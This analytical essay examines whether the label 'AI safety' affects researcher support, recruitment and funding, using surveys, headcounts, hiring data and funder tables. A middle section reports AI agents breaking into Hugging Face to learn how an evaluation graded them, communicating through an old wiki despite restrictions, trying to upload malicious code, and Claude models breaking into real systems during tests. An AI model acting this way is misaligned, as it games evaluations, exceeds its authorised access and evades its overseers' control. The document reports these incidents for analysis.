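AI Impacts gives a slightly higher figure for 2016, 49%, with 14% choosing "much more". Whichever source is used for 2016, the share choosing "much more" had more than doubled by 2022, to a third. AI Impacts found about the same share in 2023.

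#### Who replied

The surveys had low response rates. Zhang and colleagues heard from 524 of 3,030 researchers (17%). AI Impacts heard from 738 of about 4,271 in 2022 (17%) and from 2,778 of the 18,459 it reached in 2023 (15%). People who care about safety may be more willing to fill in a survey about the future of AI, which would make support for safety work look higher than it is. AI Impacts tried to limit this in 2023 by keeping its invitations vague and offering $50 for a reply.

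Only a large non-response bias would eliminate the majority. With a 15% response rate and 70% support among respondents, overall support would drop below half only if fewer than about 46% of non-respondents wanted more safety research. Zhang and colleagues looked up a random sample of 446 non-respondents and found that fewer were PhD students (20%, compared with 33% of respondents) and that they had more citations. If senior researchers are more sceptical than their students, the surveys overstate support somewhat.

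#### Adding bias to the definition

The extra example in 2023 was work to identify and reduce bias in AI models. AI Impacts showed it to a random group of respondents, so the comparison is a small experiment on whether defining the term more broadly changes answers. The two groups' answers differed by about 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56).

Mentioning bias in the AI Impacts survey neither put researchers off AI safety nor attracted them to it. People who complain that "AI safety" has come to cover too many subjects would have expected the first effect, and supporters of a wide definition the second. The test was weak, though, because bias was one of five examples shown to respondents, and AI Impacts ran the survey before American politicians had focused much on bias.

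### Support with reservations

Researchers may want society to fund more safety research without wanting to do it themselves. AI Impacts also gave researchers a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2022, 58% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but 27% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, while 40% thought it less valuable. The 2023 respondents also rated the problem as important and hard, but did not consider it a better use of their time than other problems.

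Zhang and colleagues found that AI researchers favoured familiar kinds of safety. When asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues over the next ten years, the researchers put safe self-driving cars and the prevention of critical system failures, such as a power cut lasting several days, among the top five. They gave less importance than the American public did to making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". An engineer would recognise the first two as safety problems, whereas the last is closer to what people worried about extinction mean by the word.

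Many researchers also doubt the judgement of people who worry about AI. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them to what extent people's concerns about future risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". They may have been thinking of the general public rather than colleagues who work on safety. But the typical respondent to the survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similar at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Many of those who thought the public confused must therefore have taken the danger fairly seriously.

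### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a survey about why some experts dismiss existential risks from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

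The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took these from objections that AI experts had raised in interviews with another researcher, Vael Gates, in 2022. Two groups of beliefs tended to go together:

- AI as a controllable tool: future AIs will have no goals of their own, we can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown.
- AI as an uncontrollable agent: advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

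Field describes these as two world views. The analysis shows which beliefs go together, but not that most experts hold all of one set or all of the other. Of the experts surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

#### The 21% figure

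Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. For example, an AI that manages a factory and an AI that books flights would both fail at their jobs if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave them that goal.

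At least 37% of the experts in Field's study had heard of instrumental convergence, although the paper's abstract puts the figure at only 21%. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, so the remaining 16% or so must have known a little about it.

This is still low for an idea that safety researchers consider basic. But 43% of the same experts knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory, so gaps of this kind are ordinary in a field with many specialisms. And 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, so some of them had evidently accepted a version of the idea without knowing what safety researchers call it.

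#### Testing the inference

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term well, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

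These differences may arise because people who find the arguments plausible are more likely to keep reading about them, rather than because learning about safety changes anyone's mind. The correlation for instrumental convergence was also weak, at −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

The sample itself may have produced much of this correlation. It included about ten safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because it is their job and who had mostly chosen that job because they were worried. Their average score on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. Suppose that they also scored two points higher than the others on the five-step familiarity scale, and that nobody else's beliefs had anything to do with familiarity. The correlation across the whole sample would then be roughly:

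share of safety researchers × share of others × gap in familiarity × gap in belief ÷ (spread of familiarity × spread of belief)

= 0.093 × 0.907 × 2 × (−1.7) ÷ (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19

The two-point gap is an assumption, and the spread of 1.3 is an estimate from Field's percentages. But the result is close to the −0.23 that Field found, so ten people could account for most of Field's result. Repeating the analysis without the safety researchers would show whether this is true.

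Self-selection further weakens the inference. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to respond, and sceptics less willing. The missing sceptics matter most if they know the literature well, because they would contradict the theory. Yann LeCun almost certainly knows the arguments, yet Field cites him as putting the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero.

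Field also had respondents read one of four passages and then rate the statements again. The passages included one by Russell on alignment and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, you would expect Russell's explanation to reduce it, but the reading took only five minutes and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

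Some of the written comments suggest a different cause. One respondent dismissed the passage as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests they had met the argument before. Others objected to extrapolating trends into the future. Gates's interviews also suggest a different cause. According to Field, they showed that machine-learning researchers prefer technical, unphilosophical material written by people in their own field.

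Field connects this to the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between two approaches to AI risk. People who take the engineering approach start from faults in existing systems and ask which will get worse. Those who take the philosophical approach imagine very advanced systems and reason backwards, often using thought experiments that seem absurd given today's systems. So an engineer may dislike how safety people argue but still agree that a particular fault needs fixing. Reading more work in the philosophical style might only strengthen that dislike.

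Scepticism about catastrophe did not amount to contempt for safety research. Only 17% of respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Industry respondents rejected this claim even more firmly than safety researchers did, but both groups were too small for the difference to mean much.

### Researchers who avoid the name

All these respondents read the phrase "AI safety research" or something close to it, usually with a definition. People who avoid the phrase in conversation provide a different kind of evidence. David Krueger gives the two best examples in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. One researcher said they worked on alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff", and Yarin Gal accepted the term "safety" but not "existential safety".

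In both examples, the speaker was avoiding association with worries about extinction. The first took "safety" to mean such worries and chose another word, while Gal understood "safety" more broadly and rejected only the label that mentions extinction. Krueger adds that five years earlier the first researcher might have said the opposite, because "alignment" was then the word more closely tied to extinction. If so, the disapproval moved from one word to the other along with the association with extinction, as Pinker's treadmill would predict.

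Two remarks are limited evidence, and Krueger, who has strong views about the terminology, reports both. The first researcher is anonymous, and we don't know what they meant by "crazy". Gal may have declined the label only because it didn't describe his work. The remarks show that some researchers draw these distinctions, but not how many do or whether anyone has lost a job or a collaborator as a result. Krueger concludes that confusion over the term has not harmed the discussion too badly.

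Researchers can also avoid the word "safety" in print. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists from industry, academia and civil society to rate 105 research areas for importance and tractability. It calls the whole field "AI reliability and security", though it cites an international consensus document on "AI safety research priorities" as an overview of the same field. The survey came out in May 2025, three months after the British institute changed its name. The timing suggests that "safety" had become awkward for some audiences, but "reliability" also reasonably describes much of the work.

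### The dispute with cybersecurity professionals

"Security" is not a neutral alternative to "safety", because it already names a profession whose members have their own methods and some strong opinions about AI safety. Booth's October 2026 TIME article, *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, describes the two communities clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

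The immediate cause was a series of break-ins by AI agents that summer. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, an attempt to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Others used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, safety researchers largely saw these incidents as a crisis of alignment. They expect such incidents to become more common and more damaging as agents grow more capable and learn to hide their reasoning. Security practitioners largely saw them as failures by companies to take basic precautions, and many people elsewhere in technology blamed ineptitude or negligence.

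Each side therefore thinks the other has missed the main point. A security professional may hear talk of misaligned agents as an excuse for a company that failed to isolate a test properly. A safety researcher may answer that better isolation would not explain why the agents tried to break out, and that a more capable agent might get past it.

#### Two explanations of the same break-in

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it called these incidents mainly operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. In the Scientific American article *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall takes the change in explanation as a sign that the leading companies can't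 decide how to address the problem.

The two explanations are compatible, because the harm could have been prevented either by properly isolating the test or by using agents with no inclination to break in, even on an open connection. Which failure to fix first is a practical question. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far have "generally been security incidents". He said that alignment looks much harder than his own work, and that this is a reason to start with better security.

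Kapoor and Narayanan mostly side with the security camp. They think known methods of AI control, techniques that limit what an agent can do whatever its aims, would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They would put extra money into control before alignment. But they reject the idea that companies need only apply thirty-year-old security methods, because control will have to improve as agents do. One reason, Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne told Hall, is that defenders developed their practices against human attackers, who have to sleep, not against 10,000 agents working together.

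Kapoor and Narayanan have long been sceptical of predictions that AI will run out of control. But they concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure.

#### Authority, money and access

Part of the dispute is about who speaks for the public. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra briefed US senators on the dangers of AI. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, complained that nobody from cybersecurity, digital forensics or incident response was in the room. Lee also doubted that people believe their own estimates of doom, since none of them seem to be cashing in their retirement accounts. This is a poor test, because someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within a decade would probably still need a pension.

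Casey Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, makes a similar complaint about the AI companies. In *Dichotomies*, Ellis (2026) denies that the leading American laboratories are the authority on cybersecurity, and thinks their leaders are only now seeing risks that security people have warned about for more than thirty years. But Ellis welcomes the attention they have brought. Ellis also predicts a severe wave of attacks and adds that this isn't "a doomer take", so the "doomer" label carries some stigma among security professionals too.

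Lisa Thee, a commissioner at the Global Council for Responsible AI, argues in Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026) that after years of discussion about principles and future risks, engineering, legal and technical experts should now lead AI safety work. She wants it to follow the example of cybersecurity, where organisations set requirements, test them and prove compliance. She does not object to the term "AI safety" and uses it for this work.

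Whoever leads will influence what counts as proof that a system is safe. A security auditor would check whether a model's safeguards work. An alignment researcher would also test how the model behaves when its inputs suggest there are none. A company could pass the first test and fail the second, so the choice of examiner affects which products reach the market and which research gets funded.

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that companies mainly hurt defenders by restricting what their models will do in cybersecurity. Attackers can use models with downloadable weights, which are only a few months behind the best ones, and remove the safety training. They have little reason to use a company's service, where staff can watch and block them. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing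 it. Saxe would therefore make the strongest capabilities widely available, with monitoring for abuse.

The argument depends on defenders adopting the tools quickly and fixing the flaws they find. Ellis, who shares much of Saxe's outlook, expects AI to be able to rewrite a lot of today's software within 18 months but doesn't believe anyone could deploy the new versions that fast. During such a delay, wide access could help attackers more than defenders.

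The two sides in this conflict share many interests. More than 100 organisations, including Trail of Bits, HackerOne and Anthropic, signed an open letter that OpenAI released in August 2026 calling for collective work on cyberdefence. The critics named here are a few prominent people, not a representative sample of their profession. Several work for or founded companies that sell security services.

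Governments and researchers who replace "safety" with "security" reassure politicians, but they may worsen friction with security professionals, who can see the new name as a claim to expertise that newcomers to their field have not earned.

### Word, work or people

Large majorities of researchers wanted more safety work in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and few of Field's respondents thought it a waste of time. Researchers are more divided about existential safety. Many take the danger seriously, but fewer think existential safety is the best thing to work on now, and some find the usual arguments for it speculative.

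There is better evidence of irritation with people who work on AI safety than with the term itself. Security professionals resent outsiders who get senators' attention, and some engineers dislike the way safety people argue. Most of these critics use the phrase "AI safety" without apparent discomfort. Researchers who avoid the phrase, or accept it only in its broad sense, seem not to want to be mistaken for people who work on extinction risk.

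That last point rests on a few remarks, and the large surveys can't test it. AI Impacts collected its most recent answers in October 2023, before "AI safety" became a partisan phrase in the United States, and every respondent saw that phrase. AI Impacts already gives different wordings to random groups, so its next survey could test whether the label changes researchers' answers. Nobody has yet run that kind of experiment on the public.

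## Does the word deter recruits?

A researcher can say in a survey that society needs more safety work and still not want to do it. A disliked name could shrink the field at several points. A student might never look into the subject, an engineer might close the job advertisement, an employer might turn down a candidate, or someone who has joined might leave. The first two losses are the hardest to count, because employers never hear from the people involved.

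### The size of the field

Organisations known for AI safety work had a combined staff of about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, according to two counts. Two people working half-time count as one full-time equivalent.

| Kind of work | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

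The last column spreads three years of growth evenly. For the total:

growth per year = (1,100 ÷ 400)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.40

Some of this growth comes from better counting. The later count includes more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, while the earlier one includes fewer than 50, so the 2022 figure was probably too low as well. A curve fitted to the later data alone still shows fast growth in technical staff, at 21% a year since 2010.

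The later count dates from September 2025, seven months after JD Vance's speech in Paris, so most of the growth came before the American government turned against the phrase. The growth rate also cannot show how many more people would have joined if the field had a different name.

A bigger problem is that both counts find people through their employers. An academic safety researcher objected that many colleagues do safety work full-time without using the word "safety" or belonging to an organisation that uses it. The 2025 list gives OpenAI 25 FTEs, 15 of them technical. Six months later, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that about 373 people at four companies, or 3.4% of their staff, worked on making AI safe, including some 200 at OpenAI. OpenAI can hardly have hired 175 safety staff in six months, so most of the gap must come from what each count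 treats as safety work.

The 2025 list also overcounts in places. It includes the AI Now Institute, which objected to Britain's new security partnerships and has little to do with existential safety. It credits a Cambridge research centre with 25 full-time equivalents, although someone who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. It also lists Apart Research twice.

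Higher totals have similar problems. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* put the number of full-time safety researchers worldwide in 2025 at 2,000 to 3,500, but an automated check on the same site found that the cited source gave only "a few thousand people" working on major AI risks. Nobody appears to have published a count of the whole field for 2026.

If researchers dropped the word "safety" but carried on with the same work, a count by employer would fall as though they had left, and the drop could be mistaken for deterrence. Silva and Oduro avoided this problem by classifying conference papers by topic, and they too found rapid growth up to 2025.

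### Hearing of the field

A label can put people off a job before they know what it involves. Jasmine Sun, the journalist who called "doomer" a low-status label, described how this affects recruitment in her June 2026 interview with Qureshi. AI companies pay enormous salaries because so few people can do the work, so Sun thinks a culture's beliefs matter mainly through the work young people choose, including whether they choose safety or making models more capable. She expects that some "very impressionable" people will never enter the field if being careful looks "doomery".

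If the word deterred many recruits, programmes for newcomers should be short of applicants. The usual way in is a fellowship, a few months of paid research under a mentor. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and according to an April 2026 estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish that year. One programme, Pivotal, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. If acceptance rates stayed roughly constant, as one observer of these programmes guessed, applications must have grown by a factor of about two and a half.

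Students also meet the phrase early, through university "AI safety" groups, which are one of the field's main sources of recruits. These groups reach many students, and many of their organisers later want research careers. If the name repelled most students, the groups would probably have changed it.

Sun could answer that she meant a narrower group, people in Silicon Valley's AI circles. If the label kept a few hundred exceptionally able programmers out of safety work, application numbers might not show it. Interest in AI has also risen generally, which could hide a modest deterrent effect.

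### Applying

At the next step, a person knows what the work is but may not want "AI safety" on a CV. Someone who hopes to work for a Republican senator later has a reason to hesitate, and so does an academic whose department thinks the subject is science fiction.

Acceptance rates are poor evidence about people deterred by the word "safety". They are based on applications, so a student who applies to ten programmes is counted ten times, and someone who stays away isn't counted at all. Suppose a fellowship has 30 places and receives 1,000 applications, while its name puts off another 200 people. It accepts 3% of applicants, and would have accepted 2.5% if those 200 had applied. Its staff would see far more applicants than places in both cases. But if the missing 200 included most of the potential applicants with ten years' experience, the programme would have lost the people it most needed.

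A stigma may deter senior people more than junior ones. Students have little reputation to lose, and may even gain some in a university safety group. A security manager's colleagues and clients may think AI safety people are amateurs, given the friction between the two professions. Experienced political staff are the most likely to be put off, since their job includes knowing which words their party dislikes. But very senior people can express unpopular opinions at less risk. Geoffrey Hinton's reputation survived his warnings about extinction, though a junior researcher's might not have.

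The application process may deter more people than the word "safety" does. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an unsuccessful applicant describes spending 22 hours applying to MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, including 4 on the general form, 13 on separate applications to individual mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a trial task. The applicant had heard that MATS accepted about 8% of applicants in that round, which is a high rate for the field.

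Students can get more out of the time they spend applying by reusing their answers for other fellowships, as the applicant recommends. A manager with a full-time job has less time and more to give up. If she abandons the form after three hours, an outside observer could easily conclude that the word "safety" deterred her.

### Being selected

A safety organisation is unlikely to hold the word "safety" against a candidate. Using the word may even help, because these employers look for people who know the field and share its aims, and a candidate who avoids it could seem uncommitted. At the hiring stage, a stigma would do more harm to people trying to leave the field for a university or a government department, but there are no figures on how those employers treat a safety background.

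Employers in the field complain about a shortage of experienced people. They struggle to find researchers who can supervise others, managers, heads of operations and security specialists. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 to find out why. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality drops. Organisations without spare supervisors therefore hire only people who need almost no supervision and turn away juniors who might have become supervisors in a few years.

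They also rely heavily on personal references, because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision. Teichman's interviewees trusted the word of a known safety researcher far more than academic recommendations because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". This puts experienced outsiders at a disadvantage, since their excellent references may come from people unknown in the field.

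The vacancies reflect this. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected all 69 jobs that eight safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title such as director or chief of staff. Only 11 advertisements specified a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four. The sample is small, and organisations fill many senior jobs without advertising them. Anthropic's vacancies, most of them outside safety, had nearly the same share of junior jobs, which suggests that the shortage of openings for beginners isn't unique to safety.

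#### Why experienced people are scarce

Rapid growth would produce a shortage of experienced people whatever the field was called. If the field had 400 staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, at most 36% of the 2025 staff could have worked in it for three years. For non-technical work, the maximum is 20%. The true shares may be higher because the 2022 count missed people, but an organisation that wants somebody with five years in the field still has few candidates.

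The same arithmetic explains why so many junior candidates are competing for jobs. If 80% of 2,000 fellows wanted to stay in the field in 2026, 1,600 people would be looking for work. A field of 1,100 people growing by 40% a year adds about 440 jobs, or one for nearly every four of them. Some fellows attend two programmes or find work that the count misses, so the real ratio is lower, but competition is clearly still stiff.

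Employers get round the shortage in some jobs by hiring experienced people from other fields. An accountant, for example, needs to know very little about AI. But someone who runs a fellowship or advises donors has to know which organisations do good work and who the good mentors are. That is hard to learn from outside the field, and most of the programmes that teach it select for research ability. As a result, organisations often have to choose between a committed junior and a senior manager who doesn't know the field. Jobs like these can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the requirements.

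Pay also matters. Research jobs usually pay better than operations jobs, so students who might have made good managers become researchers instead. Founding or leading a safety organisation is riskier than doing research and often brings little extra money or status, the reverse of most companies.

Policy jobs have obstacles of their own. Many require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Teichman found that technically strong candidates often didn't know how government works, something that takes time in government to learn. At least a few policy fellowships have left places empty despite plenty of applications.

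AI has made the problem worse. Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed. Junior engineers tend to accept the bad code, and somebody has to rewrite it. Employers expect to need fewer people for routine technical work within two to five years.

Teichman does not list the field's name among the obstacles. This is some evidence that the name doesn't deter recruits, but hiring managers mostly know about the people who apply. They would not hear from a professor who ignored an advertisement because the phrase "AI safety" annoyed him.

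The timing of the shortage is better evidence. In a 2023 survey, people in the field already said they particularly needed information security experts. American politicians had not yet turned against the word "safety", so hostility from the Trump administration can't have caused the shortage, though it may have prolonged it. Few programmes trained people for this work then, and few did in spring 2026, when nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on one popular job board called for security skills.

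Some employers have begun to remove these obstacles. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists two additions from the autumn of 2026: the Anthropic Residency, which pays established technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. If experienced people apply in large numbers, pay and the lack of a suitable route will look like the main reasons they stayed away before. Even that result would not fully rule out the word as a deterrent, because neither programme has "safety" in its name.

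### Staying

Most people who get into AI safety programmes seem to stay in the field. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. A compilation of results from several fellowships gives a similar figure, though its compiler warned that it might be unreliable. Other programmes may well do worse than MATS, whose name helps its alumni find jobs.

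High retention suggests that few people who accept the label at the start later find it unbearable. It doesn't rule out a stigma, because people who strongly disliked the label would rarely have applied. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026), a job advertisement from August, shows confidence about demand, since the new employee would help MATS double its staff and fill more than 40 jobs a year.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

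Staff may also leave because their employer pushes them out. News broke at the start of October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation into how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager.

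All three say the reasons OpenAI gave them are implausible. Korbak says the company told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that its IT staff never removed that access, although she asked them to when she no longer needed it.

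In a joint letter, the three also denied telling a news site about their worries that OpenAI's newest model was hard to monitor. They urged OpenAI to keep its models easy to monitor and to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

OpenAI says it found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also released a memo in which a research leader said that OpenAI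 strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled or how. Its general explanation could be true. A company that lets outsiders examine its internal records needs rules about what staff may show them, and someone who cares about safety can break those rules. But if Korbak's account is accurate, his contact with METR was central to the decision.

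The former employees accuse OpenAI of punishing certain safety work, or the people who did it too openly. Neither account is about the phrase "AI safety". OpenAI had a safety team before the dismissals and kept it afterwards, and Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. If his job had been called "reliability research" and he had sent METR the same messages, the dispute would presumably have been the same.

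The dismissals could still affect recruitment, even if OpenAI's account is correct. A candidate choosing between a safety job and another job at the company may see that three safety staff were dismissed with little public explanation and decide that the other job is more secure. Wang wrote that any of her former colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The letter says that current employees are afraid to speak up, but gives no figures. In July, before the dismissals, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. The number who signed a similar letter now would give some idea of whether staff have become more cautious about speaking out, though a change could also mean that people had changed their minds about the policy.

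The July letter called slowing down "pacing", a term that the three say Wang coined and that Amodei later used. So at least one person in the field was looking for a new term, but to name a policy that had no settled name rather than to avoid an old one.

### Do candidates and employers avoid the word?

First-hand accounts of avoidance are scarce. The clearest is the "crazy safety stuff" remark in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. The colleague who objected to the headcount said it is fairly common for academics not to call their work safety, but he was describing how they present themselves and didn't say they disliked the word. I found no candidate who reported turning down a job because of the word.

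Job advertisements have moved towards narrower titles. The operator of an AI safety job board warns that anyone who searches only for "AI Safety Engineer" will miss 90% of the market. Employers now advertise for people to build tests of dangerous capabilities, attack models to find their weaknesses, or check compliance with new laws. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* found that Anthropic was hiring machine-learning engineers for a team called "Safeguards", while OpenAI's advertised safety jobs were in traditional security.

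This could be avoidance, but specialisation explains it at least as well. Hospitals advertise for cardiologists and radiographers rather than "health workers", and that doesn't suggest "health" has become a pejorative. The 90% figure is also an impression from reading advertisements. When the job board's operator asked employers whether they were phasing the term out internally, nobody answered. The board has "AI safety" in its name, presumably because job hunters search for those words.

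MATS uses both vocabularies and doesn't seem to be avoiding the word "safety". Its job advertisements describe the field without it, as research on alignment, control, security and governance. But a few lines later, the advertisement for a *Senior Research Manager* mentions that the new employee will support "the development of AI safety researchers".

Larkin put "AI Safety" in the title of her guide, though she wrote it for people outside the usual routes into AI, the readers most likely to be put off by an insiders' term with a bad reputation.

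### Testing the effect on applications

An employer could test whether the word deters recruits by inviting qualified people who had not applied before to apply for a job. Every invitation would list the same duties, pay and location, but half, chosen at random, would describe the job as "AI safety research" and the other half as "research on preventing harm from AI systems". The effect of the label would be the difference in application rates between the two groups. A survey asking the public about differently named jobs would not answer the question, since few respondents could do those jobs.

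Both invitations should describe the duties first. Otherwise recipients might imagine different work under each name, and the result would partly reflect that difference. The employer's name should not contain "safety". Colleagues in the same department should get the same version because they may compare invitations.

The main difficulty is sample size. If 2% of people apply under the plain description, the employer would need about 10,800 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%, a loss of a quarter of the applicants. Counting clicks on the advertisement would require fewer people. About 3,200 for each version would be enough to detect a fall from 10% to 8%, though clicking doesn't commit anyone to applying. Assigning whole departments to one version would raise both numbers somewhat.

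No single safety organisation knows 20,000 qualified senior people, so several would have to run the experiment together. They would need to analyse senior and junior recipients separately, because "AI safety" might attract students while putting off experienced engineers, and the two effects could cancel out in the combined results.

In the meantime, researchers could use existing records from Britain's AI Security Institute, which knows how many people applied for each job before and after it dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025. Comparing these records with those for similar jobs elsewhere in government would show whether the number of applications changed at that point, and whether the applicants had more experience. The institute announced a narrower remit on the same day, so the comparison should use jobs whose duties stayed the same, such as testing whether models can help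 with biological weapons.

Whichever method they use, employers should track applicants through to job offers. A name that cuts applications by a quarter does no harm if the employer would have rejected everyone who stayed away, but losing two people who could each have supervised five juniors would do a lot of harm.

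## Has the word affected philanthropic and company money?

Safety organisations that can't find enough senior staff have had less trouble raising money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, estimates what thirteen funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund projects in public, is one of the thirteen.

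Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. It gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
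| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |
| **Total without Coefficient** | **157** | **852** |

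On these figures, the total more than tripled in a year, from about $0.57 billion to $1.85 billion. Without Coefficient, it rose more than fivefold, from $0.16 billion to $0.85 billion. Donors as a group have clearly not abandoned AI safety, though the table overstates how fast their giving grew.

### Why the growth is smaller than it looks

Five of the thirteen funders have a zero or no figure for 2025, but a missing figure doesn't mean the funder gave nothing. For example, Astralis, which pools money from donors in several countries, had spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and the German investor behind the GTR fund had supported safety groups since 2023. The total for the eight funders with an amount in both columns rose from $566 million to $1,436 million, about 2.5 times as much. Without Coefficient, the total for the other seven rose from $157 million to $436 million,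 2.8 times as much, not 5.4.

The 2026 column also mixes grants with plans. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, stated its $200 million target in hiring materials that it later took down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, made after the foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. By November the foundation had not published a list of those grants. These two figures make up more than half of the $852 million from funders other than Coefficient.

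Some money may be counted twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share the work of choosing grants, handles money from several people and funds that also give in other ways. But even if every dollar from BlueDot, Lightcone Commons and Manifund were also counted in another row, removing the duplicates would cut the 2026 total by only $64 million, or about 3.5%.

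The evidence for Coefficient's billion is stronger. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund describes the billion as money for catastrophic risks, which could include pandemics, but Coefficient counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year.

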